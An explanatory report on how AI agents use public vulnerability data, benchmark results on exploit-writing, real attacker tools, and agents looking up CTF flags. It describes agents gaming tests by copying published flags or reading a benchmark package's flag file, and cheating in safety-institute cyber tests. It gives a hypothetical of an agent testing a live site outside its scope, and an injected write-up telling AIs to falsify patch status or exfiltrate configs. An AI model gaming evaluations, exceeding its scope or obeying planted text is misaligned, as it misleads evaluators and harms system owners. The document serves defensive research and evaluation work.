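# AI agents that rely on web content for exploit development, and the risks of unverified vulnerability information

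## How AI agents use public information about software flaws

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a command, reads the result and chooses again. Security teams use agents to deal with software flaws, and attackers use them to exploit the same flaws. In both cases the agent usually begins by searching public databases, vendors' notices, code repositories and blogs for information about the flaw, then acts on what it finds. Much of this material is reliable, but some of it is wrong or made up, and some is meant to harm whoever uses it. People have always had to read such pages with care, but an agent can go from reading a page to running a command in seconds, often with nobody watching, so a bad page does more damage.

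### Where the information comes from

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's data. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of one. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it normally receives a CVE record, a numbered entry in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. *Never Emitted* (2026), a study of GitHub's vulnerability data, reports that 543 organisations have authority to issue these records. Many are software makers that catalogue flaws in their own products. Others include research groups, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties.

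The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) requires an issuer to have only "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, and the issuer should normally accept the software maker's word that one does. An issuer that still cannot decide after an honest effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can discuss the issue under one name. This is sensible for a catalogue, but it makes a CVE number weak evidence that the vulnerability is real. Errors may be corrected later or not at all. A record can start from an outside researcher's claim, which the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* gives as an example of how disputes over accuracy begin. The issuer can then tag the record as disputed or reject it, with an explanation.

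Most people find these records in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs. Its analysts add a severity score, a label for the type of flaw and a list of vulnerable versions. They work only from public material, and an experienced colleague checks the result. The NVD "does not actively perform vulnerability testing" and depends on vendors, researchers and coordinators for its facts. After submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) stopped trying to add details to every record, and many have gone without them since April 2026. NIST now gives priority to software that the federal government uses, critical software, and flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps that catalogue and has stricter entry requirements, including evidence that attackers have used the flaw.

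An advisory is a notice from a vendor, researcher or database that describes a vulnerability and its fix. Vendors check their own advisories. GitHub, the code-hosting site, runs a large advisory database in which staff review some entries for validity. The rest arrive automatically from the National Vulnerability Database, and GitHub does not check them for validity or completeness. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 288,604 advisories, of which GitHub had reviewed 23,563, about 8%, by August 2025. The share is low partly because many of the unreviewed advisories concern software outside the package collections that GitHub covers. An agent that searches by CVE number may find either a reviewed or an unreviewed advisory.

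A proof of concept, or PoC, is published code said to show that an attacker can exploit a vulnerability. Anyone with a GitHub account can post one, and nobody has to run it first. By contrast, staff at the Exploit Database, a curated archive, verify submissions and test them in a lab "when possible".

A write-up is an account of how someone exploited a vulnerability or solved a hacking exercise, often a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the player has to recover a secret string called the flag. Researchers, security firms and hobbyists publish write-ups on their own sites and edit them as they see fit. Even a good write-up can be unclear. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) describes how h0wdy, who writes attack-detection rules at the security firm GreyNoise, read the original blog post on two related Cisco flaws and could not tell which CVE number belonged to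 which flaw until researchers at another company clarified it when asked.

An agent that finds the same statement on four sites can appear to have confirmed it, even though all four may have copied it from one person. A software maker that issues its own CVE records must also publish advisories or similar information, which the CVE Program's rules forbid from contradicting the records. The NVD takes in the record and works from its references, and GitHub imports from the NVD. If the maker gets a version number wrong, the error can end up in the advisory, the CVE record, the NVD and GitHub.

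### Why defenders and attackers use agents

Defenders use AI agents mainly because there are too many new flaws to handle by hand. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system at Amazon Web Services, reports that the NVD published more than 48,000 vulnerabilities in 2025. There were more than fifteen times as many severe ones as an internal team could write detection rules for by hand. A detection rule is a pattern that picks out an attack in network traffic or logs. Amazon's system uses a language model to draft these rules from structured public descriptions of each flaw, then tests them on synthetic requests and real traffic. A security engineer makes the final decision. Defenders also read public attack code because it is available sooner than detection rules. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) found that a public PoC is available weeks before any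 rule for the same flaw.

Agents also reproduce flaws. In *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026), five agents work in a fixed order to build a small vulnerable application from the details in a CVE record, attack it and write detection rules from the traces. The system got at least some evidence of exploitation for 67.8% of 603 CVEs, at $1.50 each. Because the agents built the application from the record themselves, a successful attack shows that the record's description is internally consistent, but not that the real product has the flaw. Patching is simpler in outline. The agent reads the fixed version number in the advisory, updates the project's dependency list and runs the tests.

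Another common task is to determine exposure, meaning whether a known flaw affects a particular system. Many earlier tests of hacking agents used a zero-day setting, in which the testers tell the agent nothing about the vulnerability it must find. In *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) gave agents a real project's code and a CVE number for a flaw in one of its outside components. The agents had to look up the rest, as a human analyst does when a scanner reports a flaw.

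Attackers want the same public material for the opposite purpose. A one-day vulnerability is one that has become public but that some owners have not yet patched. It comes with a description of where the weakness lies, which an agent can use against many targets at once. Such attacks have also occurred outside the laboratory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of the first espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

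### The loop in four steps

Suppose a company asks its agent whether a new flaw in Tarnbrook, an imaginary library that converts uploaded documents, affects its staging server. A staging server is a private copy of a website where developers test changes before releasing them to customers. The agent has a login on that server, the flaw's CVE number and access to the web. Its scope, meaning the systems it may test and the actions it may take, is limited to the staging server.

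The agent first searches the web and retrieves the CVE record, the vendor's advisory, a GitHub repository with a PoC and a write-up. Next it accepts the text as true. This step is easy to miss because nothing visible happens. The pages are added to the model's working text, and the statement that every version before 4.2 has the flaw becomes a premise for later steps. The agent then plans to find out which version the server runs, check whether the site uses the faulty conversion feature, and perhaps run the PoC to make sure. Finally it runs those commands, then reports its findings, upgrades the software or shuts something down. The output of each command is added as more text and the loop starts again, so a false premise from the first round can affect how the agent interprets the evidence in the second.

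If the pages are accurate, all this is useful. The server turns out to run version 4.1, the site uses the feature, and an engineer gets a short report recommending an upgrade.

### Five ways the text can fail

An honest report of a real flaw can still get a detail wrong. Version ranges are known to be unreliable. In the hand-labelled sample behind *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (2026), 85% of the NVD's version records started too early, in the worst case by 9,765 days (almost 27 years). This is probably because descriptions tend to give only the version that fixed the problem, so analysts mark everything older as vulnerable. Labels for the type of flaw are more reliable. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), an audit of 15,556 records, found that 3.63% contradicted the evidence. In 15.3% of cases, the NVD was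 right and the AI classifier used for comparison was wrong. A version range that is too wide could lead the agent to take the staging server offline, or force through an upgrade that breaks the site, over a flaw the server never had. If the range is too narrow, the agent reports a vulnerable server as safe and leaves it open to attack.

Text can also describe a flaw or an exploit method that does not exist. Language models now produce a good deal of this text, and fake PoCs have become common enough to waste specialists' time. In the example, the agent runs an invented PoC against the staging server, nothing happens, and it reports that the server is safe, although a real exploit would have worked. This may be worse than having no PoC, because the report now includes a test that seems to support the wrong conclusion. Defenders also plant decoys, which are fake services, files or credentials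 meant to mislead or detect intruders, and an agent that finds one may report it as a real weakness.

Some proof-of-concept exploits (PoCs) contain malicious code that attacks whoever runs them. If an agent downloads and runs one on a machine that also holds the login for a staging server, an attacker could steal that login. Careful teams run PoCs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

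A page may contain instructions for the agent, which can cause harm once the agent reads them, even if it runs nothing it has downloaded. The Tarnbrook write-up might include a passage, perhaps invisible to a human visitor, instructing any AI system to record the server as already patched or to send the server's configuration files to an outside address. An agent that follows these instructions acts with the company's own permissions.

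Finally, an agent may misapply accurate information. It may apply an advisory for Tarnbrook 4 to a server running Tarnbrook 3, or to another product with a similar name. Or it may notice that the staging server shares a database with the live site and test the flaw on the live site, which is outside its scope and in use by customers. Results from Shi and colleagues give some idea of how easily correct information leads to the wrong verdict. The flaw affected the project in only 29.3% of their 75 cases. In the rest, the most common reason was that the project never ran the faulty part of the component. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the largest share of the real cases, but was wrong about a quarter of the time when it declared a project vulnerable. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the real cases. Both did far better than conventional scanners, though 75 cases is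 a small sample. Better sources would do little to prevent errors of this kind.

These categories overlap in practice. One repository can hold an invented exploit, a password stealer and a paragraph aimed at agents.

### Why a model can take a web page for an order

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides text in material that an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues confirmed more than 15,000 instances in web pages and server responses in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026).

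SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a badly built website passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never executes anything that arrives as a surname. A language model does not have this separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and predicts what comes next. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The model processes the CV and the recruiter's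 request as the same kind of input.

Developers label which parts of a model's input came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train models to give the user's parts priority. That helps, but the labels are also input, and nothing outside the model enforces them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label.

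The problem is harder with security material than with most other text. A genuine advisory often contains instructions to upgrade to a particular version, turn off a feature, or run a command to check whether the flaw affects a system. The agent is supposed to carry out some of these, so a filter that removed every instruction would remove the fix too. It is doubtful that anyone will find a solution as clean as the one for SQL injection. David C thinks there may never be one, and advises organisations to plan for some of these attacks succeeding.

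## How much exploit-writing agents depend on published descriptions

An agent that can attack a program only after reading how to do it will usually fail or go after the wrong target if the description is wrong. An agent that can find the flaw by itself has some chance of noticing the mistake. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much agents depend on descriptions by testing them on the same flaws with and without one. In the best-known early test, the agent could exploit almost none of the flaws without a description. By 2026, a leading model could break into most of the applications in a similar test without one.

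### The one-day study of 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities in open-source software for *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Fourteen had CVE records and one came from an academic paper. Most were in websites and web applications, including three in WordPress plug-ins. The agent used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and a 91-line program that let it search and browse the web, use a terminal, run code and edit files. It had five attempts at each vulnerability, and the researchers checked by hand whether any worked.

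GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws (87%) with the CVE description and one (7%) without it. In a set this small, each flaw changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. If the 15 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 62% to 96% with the description and from about 1% to 30% without it. These ranges are far apart, so the description clearly mattered to this agent. But the sample was not random. The researchers left out closed-source software and any flaw they could not reproduce, in some cases because the CVE description was too vague, which probably favoured well-documented flaws.

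The 87% success rate also depends on allowing five attempts, since a single run succeeded only 40% of the time. Retries are cheap, though. A run cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per successful exploit, whereas Fang and colleagues estimate that an expert would cost $25 per flaw for half an hour's work. Nine other models, including GPT-3.5, exploited none of the flaws. Two open-source scanners also found none, although they could not handle several of them. GPT-4 exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, so memory does not explain its success.

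Without a description, GPT-4 correctly identified the flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of the five. With the description, it failed on only two of the 15, so it must have exploited at least two of the four flaws that it had identified but failed to exploit without the description. The description, or something the agent found with its help, must have supplied more than the flaw's location.

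### Was it the description or the web?

Ten days after the paper appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf offered an explanation for GPT-4's results. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) reported finding public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the NVD entry for each flaw linked to them, so an agent with web search could reach them in a step or two. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had acted as "an intelligent scanner and crawler", which gathered existing instructions and applied them. This is useful automation, but much less than writing an exploit from a description. GPT-4 also failed when Rohlf gave it only a CVE description, which left out a detail that the public exploits contained.

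The counts support part of this argument. GPT-4 succeeded on 13 of the 15 flaws, and 11 of the 15 had public exploits, so at least nine of its successes involved a flaw with an exploit already online.

Rohlf showed only that the agent could have copied. Its logs would show whether it did, because they would list every page it opened, but as Rohlf complained, the researchers released neither the agent's outputs nor its code. They also withheld the prompt, citing ethics, but offered it on request. Rohlf thought publication would have endangered nobody, since defenders should assume that attackers already have similar tools. Rohlf's own retry is also weak evidence, because it tested a single flaw and even the Illinois agent, with all its tools, failed in most single runs.

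Fang and colleagues compared an agent that had both a description of the vulnerability and web access with one that had no description. Without the description, an agent has little idea what to search for. They did not test an agent that had the description but no web access, so their study leaves open whether GPT-4 could have turned the description into an exploit without help from the web. It does establish that GPT-4 could use public information about a flaw to complete an attack, which no other model they tested could do.

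Chu's 2026 survey still repeats the 87% figure, giving it as a share "of a dataset", and wrongly describes the two open-source scanners as commercial. An agent that read only the survey would pick up that error.

### Teams of agents and CVE-Bench

When GPT-4 had no description, it tended to keep trying variations of one type of attack. Fang and colleagues suggested that helper agents might solve this. A follow-up from the same group, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), tried the idea with a supervisor agent that plans the attack and sends out specialists, each of which handles one type of flaw and reports back. The teams exploited flaws that nobody had described to them. These were real vulnerabilities with CVE records that the researchers did not show to the agents, so Chu's description of them as "unpublished, previously unknown" is too strong.

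*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) then put the team design through a larger test, using 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, all published within six weeks in May and June 2024. Three of the four people behind the one-day study worked on it, and this time the researchers released their data and code. Each application runs in its own sandbox, and an automatic grader checks whether the agent has succeeded in any of eight ways, such as logging in as the administrator, reading protected data or making the site unavailable.

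CVE-Bench has two settings. In the zero-day setting, the agent receives the site's address, any basic usage instructions it needs and the list of goals. In the one-day setting, it also receives the NVD description, which is often short and general. The rest of the task stays the same, so any difference in results should come from the description.

With GPT-4o and up to five attempts per task, the best agent exploited 13% of the 40 flaws (about five) in the zero-day setting and 25% (ten) in the one-day setting. The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with a description. Zhu and colleagues needed between 5 and 24 hours to set up each application and reproduce its flaw, so the half hour of expert time in the earlier cost estimate looks optimistic, even allowing for the time they spent building the software.

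One agent, AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent with no special training in security, did better without the description. Its logs include cases where it found an easier flaw than the one in the NVD. In a payroll application, for example, it got in through a weakness in the login form that was not in the CVE record. The grader accepts any of the eight outcomes, so an accurate description can lower an agent's score by directing it to a harder flaw.

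### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, is a much bigger test, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. Nearly all are memory errors, such as a program reading data beyond the space set aside for it. The agent has to produce an input file that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. A crash is well short of a takeover, but a computer can reliably check for a crash. Reproducing a known flaw from public reports still takes human experts about five hours.

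Wang and colleagues vary how much information the agent gets. At level 0 it has only the program and its source code. Level 1, the standard test, adds a description of roughly where the flaw is and what causes it, typically in about 24 words. At level 2 the agent also gets a list of the functions that were running when a known input crashed the program. Level 3 adds the patch and the patched code, which is roughly what an attacker has after a vendor releases a fix.

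GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the 1,507 flaws at level 0, without a description, and 9.4% (141 flaws) at level 1, with one. Adding the crash record and the patch raised its success much further. The gap between the first two levels was narrower for the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, of which it reproduced five without a description and eight with one. These counts are too small to show that descriptions matter less for new flaws, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the overall ratio.

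| Test and model | Flaws | Without a description | With a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4, five attempts | 15 | 7% | 87% |
| Zhu and colleagues, best GPT-4o agent, up to five attempts | 40 | 13% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 1,507 | 3.5% | 9.4% |

A description multiplied the success rate by thirteen in the first test and by two or three in the others, but the results in the table don't establish a trend because the tasks differ as much as the models do. CyberGym agents always have the source code, so they may be able to find the flaw without a description. CVE-Bench agents can get credit for exploiting flaws that nobody described.

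All three tests also used descriptions that the researchers had reason to trust. For CyberGym, GPT-4.1 rewrote developers' notes on their own patches, and Wang and colleagues removed the vague ones. Experts checked 150 of the remaining descriptions and found that only six lacked the detail needed to locate the flaw. Descriptions on the open web are much less consistent. These benchmarks measure how much a good description helps, but they don't test how much harm a bad one does.

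Wang and colleagues also tested agents on flaws that nobody had yet found, often called zero-days. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 the latest code of 431 projects, with no descriptions of flaws. The two models found 25 zero-days between them, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand. Agents found nine more by accident while trying to reproduce old flaws. So by 2025 agents could already find some flaws without a published description, though 25 in 431 projects is a low yield.

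### How far the dependence had fallen by 2026

Scores on both benchmarks then rose steeply. The best result that Wang and colleagues obtained on CyberGym was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. Later Anthropic models scored 51% (Claude Opus 4.5), 67% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 83% (Claude Mythos Preview), according to *CyberGym*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, which is Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. On CVE-Bench, AI Benchmark Digest (2026) listed GPT-5.5 first in June, with 93.1% on the first attempt.

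The CyberGym scores come from runs in which the model had a description, so they show how well it uses one. Claude Opus 4.8's result on CVE-Bench is a better guide to how much agents depend on descriptions. In a 2026 study of honeypots, or decoy systems, the model solved 26 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks without a description. The best agent of 2025 had solved only about ten with a description and about five without one. Better agent software may explain some of the improvement, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it.

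Web access could still have helped in such a test, because the flaws are old and exploits for some of them are online. Undiscovered flaws are better evidence, since they have no CVE record, advisory or PoC for the agent to look up. An agent with web access could still read about similar flaws, but it could not copy a published exploit. Mythos Preview can find undiscovered flaws in open- and closed-source software and write working exploits for them with little human steering, according to *Section 3*, another page of notes on the system card. Anthropic considered this ability dangerous enough to restrict the model to vetted partners.

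Some people think Anthropic oversold Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks but caused much less alarm when it came out. That may be a fair criticism of the publicity, but the similar results also suggest that more than one company's models can work without much help.

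Information still improves results, but the most valuable kind may now be the software's own source code. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had ten experts test Mythos Preview. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). An agent that can read the code can check an advisory against it, but it may not do so, since reading the advisory is quicker.

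Some agents will keep depending on published text however capable they become. Defensive systems such as CVE-GENIE have to start from a CVE record because their job is to reproduce the particular flaw it describes. An agent that checks whether a new CVE affects a company's servers also has to start from the record.

### Agents in real attacks

Attackers now use agents routinely, and the best-known tool is ARTEX, a free program in which the operator sets a goal and the agents plan and carry out the steps. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026 for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Attackers took it up within weeks (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*).

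Several security companies have since traced intrusions to ARTEX. CrowdStrike reported on 7 October that an attacker, probably after money, had used it to breach a finance company in South Korea. It also found that VAPOR PANDA, a group with links to China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, mostly in government and defence, in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at important moments. According to Microsoft, other attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for passwords and keys that developers had published by accident. In one case, an agent went from that search to stealing data in five minutes. Another group, which Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX when it compromised the ConnectWise Cloud Backup service and tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Many of these figures count targets, so the number of successful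 break-ins is presumably lower.

The author withdrew the code in October, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 publicly reachable ARTEX control panels between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Many belong to researchers and authorised testers rather than attackers, and the researchers counted a panel twice if it moved to a new address.

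Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for defenders, treats ARTEX as one of a growing number of similar tools. These tools have changed the speed of attacks more than the techniques. Several of the ARTEX intrusions relied on leaked keys or repeated sign-in attempts, neither of which requires a CVE record. ARTEX is therefore good evidence that attackers trust agents to act for them, but much weaker evidence about whether agents can write exploits without help.

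The clearest case in exploit writing is a framework called exploit_agent, which Google's threat analysts found on a server its operator had left exposed. They reported it in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November. According to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, whenever the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the framework compared the old code with the new, identified the likely flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, all without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

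It is harder to say how well the exploits worked, because the victims' data on the server could also have been stolen using the password-guessing tools kept there. The operator seemed most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. A comment in a settings file called the project a pilot, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

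In effect, exploit_agent does with live targets what CyberGym tests at level 3. It relies on patches, which are an unusually reliable kind of published information because they come from the software's maker and show exactly which code had to change. An agent that works from patches can ignore a wrong version range in the NVD or a fake PoC on GitHub. It still has to wait for the maker to publish a fix, and its attacks work only on systems whose owners have not installed that fix. Google expects attackers to find working from patches more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws, because the agent has a limited amount of material to examine.

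Owners of vulnerable systems have little time to react. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print management software when the flaws became public. Security researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that the security firm GreyNoise believes came from language models. In one of these break-ins, the attackers gained full administrator rights over the network within minutes.

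AI may also help attackers exploit undisclosed flaws. Google's earlier announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, describes an exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI for one such flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit. It is unclear how much of the work the model did.

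Some attackers' agents still rely on exploit code published on the web, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined an agent that had accidentally exposed its own files to the internet. It used a DeepSeek model to look for vulnerable systems, downloaded public exploit code and tried it on its targets. The quality of the exploits such agents use depends on what people upload. As Markovic notes, Google warned in its November report of a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". Attackers' agents have no better way than defenders' agents to tell these from real exploits before running them.

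## Agents that look up the answers to hacking contests

Researchers often measure an agent's hacking skill with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. These are easy to score because a program only has to compare the agent's flag with the correct one. But many solutions are on the web, sometimes with the flag included, so an agent with internet access can get credit without hacking anything. How often this happens depends heavily on whether the researchers tell the agent to search.

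### Why the answers are online

Most CTF benchmarks reuse challenges from past contests. NYU CTF Bench has 210 from contests held between 2017 and 2023, and Cybench has 40 harder ones from four professional-level contests. After a contest, players and organisers post write-ups. Benchmark makers may then republish the challenges with their flags so that other researchers can run the same test.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent's web search turns up material from the test it is taking. The researchers studied three search agents on general question sets. For about 3% of questions, the agents came across a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. *Background*, a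 page from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), repeats the 15% figure without mentioning that it applies only to the affected questions, which makes the effect sound far larger.

Training can also contaminate a test if the model has seen the answers and remembers them. Test makers can avoid that by using questions newer than the model. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that newer questions do not prevent search-time contamination, because the agent can find any answer that is online on the day of the test.

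Agents benefit much more from finding a test's answers online than from finding only its questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's answers to medical exam questions. On one set, the agent was right 19% of the time just before it opened a page containing the answer, and 79% of the time just after. Pages that gave only the question, or only the name of the test, did not reliably help.

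### One agent with a search tool

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added web search to D-CIPHER, an existing hacking agent in which one model plans and another carries out the steps. The agent had up to three attempts at each of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. It solved 12.59% without web search and 24.07% with it.

The logs contained 71 cases in which the agent looked up a published answer. In 63 of them it copied the flag, and in the other eight it used a write-up. For one challenge, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the one it needed.

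Copying probably accounts for much of the gain and could explain all of it, but the published counts are not enough to determine its share. The percentages are averages over three models, so they correspond to 68 solves out of 540 without the search tool and 130 with it, a difference of 62. If each of the 71 cases had produced a separate solve, only 59 other solves would remain, fewer than the 68 without search. But Lee and colleagues describe the 71 cases as attempts and do not report how many ended in an accepted flag. Some may be repeated tries at the same challenge, or involve challenges the agent could have solved anyway.

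The instructions changed as well as the tool. They now required the agent to search the web first, and one sample plan included an instruction to research "techniques and solutions". The experiment therefore shows what an agent may do when told to search, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would look for answers unprompted.

Two further comparisons in the paper use agents without the search tool, so they mainly test what the models memorized in training. In the first, the researchers told D-CIPHER to rely on its own reasoning and ignore prior knowledge of the challenge. Its score fell from 13.6% (49 of 360) to 9.7% (35 of 360). They tested only two models this time because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. They conclude that a significant part of the original score came from memorized or reconstructed solutions. That is plausible, but the researchers also told the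 agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge", which taken literally covers nearly everything a model has learned about hacking. Chance may also explain some of the 14-solve difference.

The second comparison used five contests in July and August 2025, while they were still running and nobody had published solutions. CTFusion, the paper's software, enters all the agents as a single team and passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so they barely affect the contest. Each agent still sees only its own progress. Across two agent programs and three models, the average success rate was 6.3% in the live contests and 14.4% on the old challenges. The live challenges may have been harder. CTFtime, a site that rates contests, gave the live contests an average weight of 39.6, against 31.6 for the old ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of difficulty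 from that of memory.

The three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, so the 6.3% is no guide to what agents can do today. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a professional tester describes entering a contest with Claude Opus 4.6, a one-line prompt and occasional steering. He or she solved almost every challenge but did not finish in the top ten. Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) reports that, more recently, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. Such models can solve more challenges without copying answers, but they are also better at finding answers to copy.

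### Tracing a flag to its source

An agent's log usually shows how it got the flag, but its final answer does not. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) built CTF-Abacus, a tool that reconstructs how the agent got it. The tool puts the agent's actions and their outputs in time order, then finds where the flag first appeared, which could be in output from the target, on an outside page, or only in the model's own reasoning. A language model then reads the log and identifies the first action, if any, that exploited the target.

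CTF-Abacus counts a flag as a genuine solve if it came from the target after such an action. If the flag came from the target without one, it labels the exploit "undemonstrated". It counts a flag from an outside page as looked up. When a flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, human reviewers decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered it or guessed.

Identifying the exploit requires judgement, so the researchers had two models from rival companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, do it separately. Security researchers also judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the tool's "genuine" verdicts and 86.7% of its "undemonstrated" ones. A simpler method, which looked only at the command that first produced the flag, could not distinguish the two groups. It marked as suspect 28.2% of the flags with an exploit behind them and 29.0%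 of the unsupported ones. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

Milner and colleagues applied the tool to 1,435 attempts by six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. The models recovered 1,056 flags. The share of flags backed by a demonstrated exploit varied by benchmark, from 62% on Cybench to a high of 87%.

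| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out by reasoning, confirmed by reviewers | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the challenge, with no exploit shown | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up outside the test | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The paper reports a combined total of 17 remembered and looked-up flags. Reviewers classed nine as remembered, which leaves eight that were looked up, or about one flag in 130.

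The challenges themselves exposed most of the unsupported flags, for example in files the agents could read without breaking in. That is usually a fault in the challenge, and a real intruder would take the file too, so the 62–87% range does not mean that agents cheated in the remaining cases. The researchers also concede that an exploit can look like a shortcut on very easy challenges.

In one of the few lookups, Claude Opus 4.8 was working on a Cybench web challenge but could not reach the target because its address did not resolve. It went to the contest organisers' public repository and found a write-up that described the attack and included the flag. Ordinary scoring would record a success even though the agent had carried out none of the steps in the write-up.

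Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports a similarly low rate in CAISI's old logs, where agents used answers from the internet to solve Cybench challenges in at least 0.3% of logs. CAISI identified three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for the other models it checked. It had not told the models that looking up flags was against the rules.

These low rates are compatible with the 71 cases in CTFusion, because the CTFusion agent had to begin with a search. The other agents could reach the internet through general tools, but they had no instruction to search first.

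AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked. Searching the internet for solutions was one of the common methods, but the figure also includes others, such as attacking the test software, so it is not a rate of web lookup.

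### Is searching cheating?

Lee and colleagues count an agent as cheating only when it relies on a published solution. They regard searching for relevant techniques and similar cases as legitimate, noting that human players normally begin this way. In one of their examples, the agent made a single general search, read an introductory guide to CTF techniques, and then found and exploited the flaw itself.

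A ban on searching can also make a test less realistic. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that on the live web, looking things up is part of the ability being tested. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists legitimate uses of internet access found in its logs, such as installing software, reading documentation and consulting a public database of factored numbers for cryptography challenges. CAISI now lets agents in cyber tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. In its version of CVE-Bench, it also dropped an overly broad rule that barred agents from looking up any further information about a flaw. CAISI thinks it reasonable for agents to download the program's source code, because human researchers often do.

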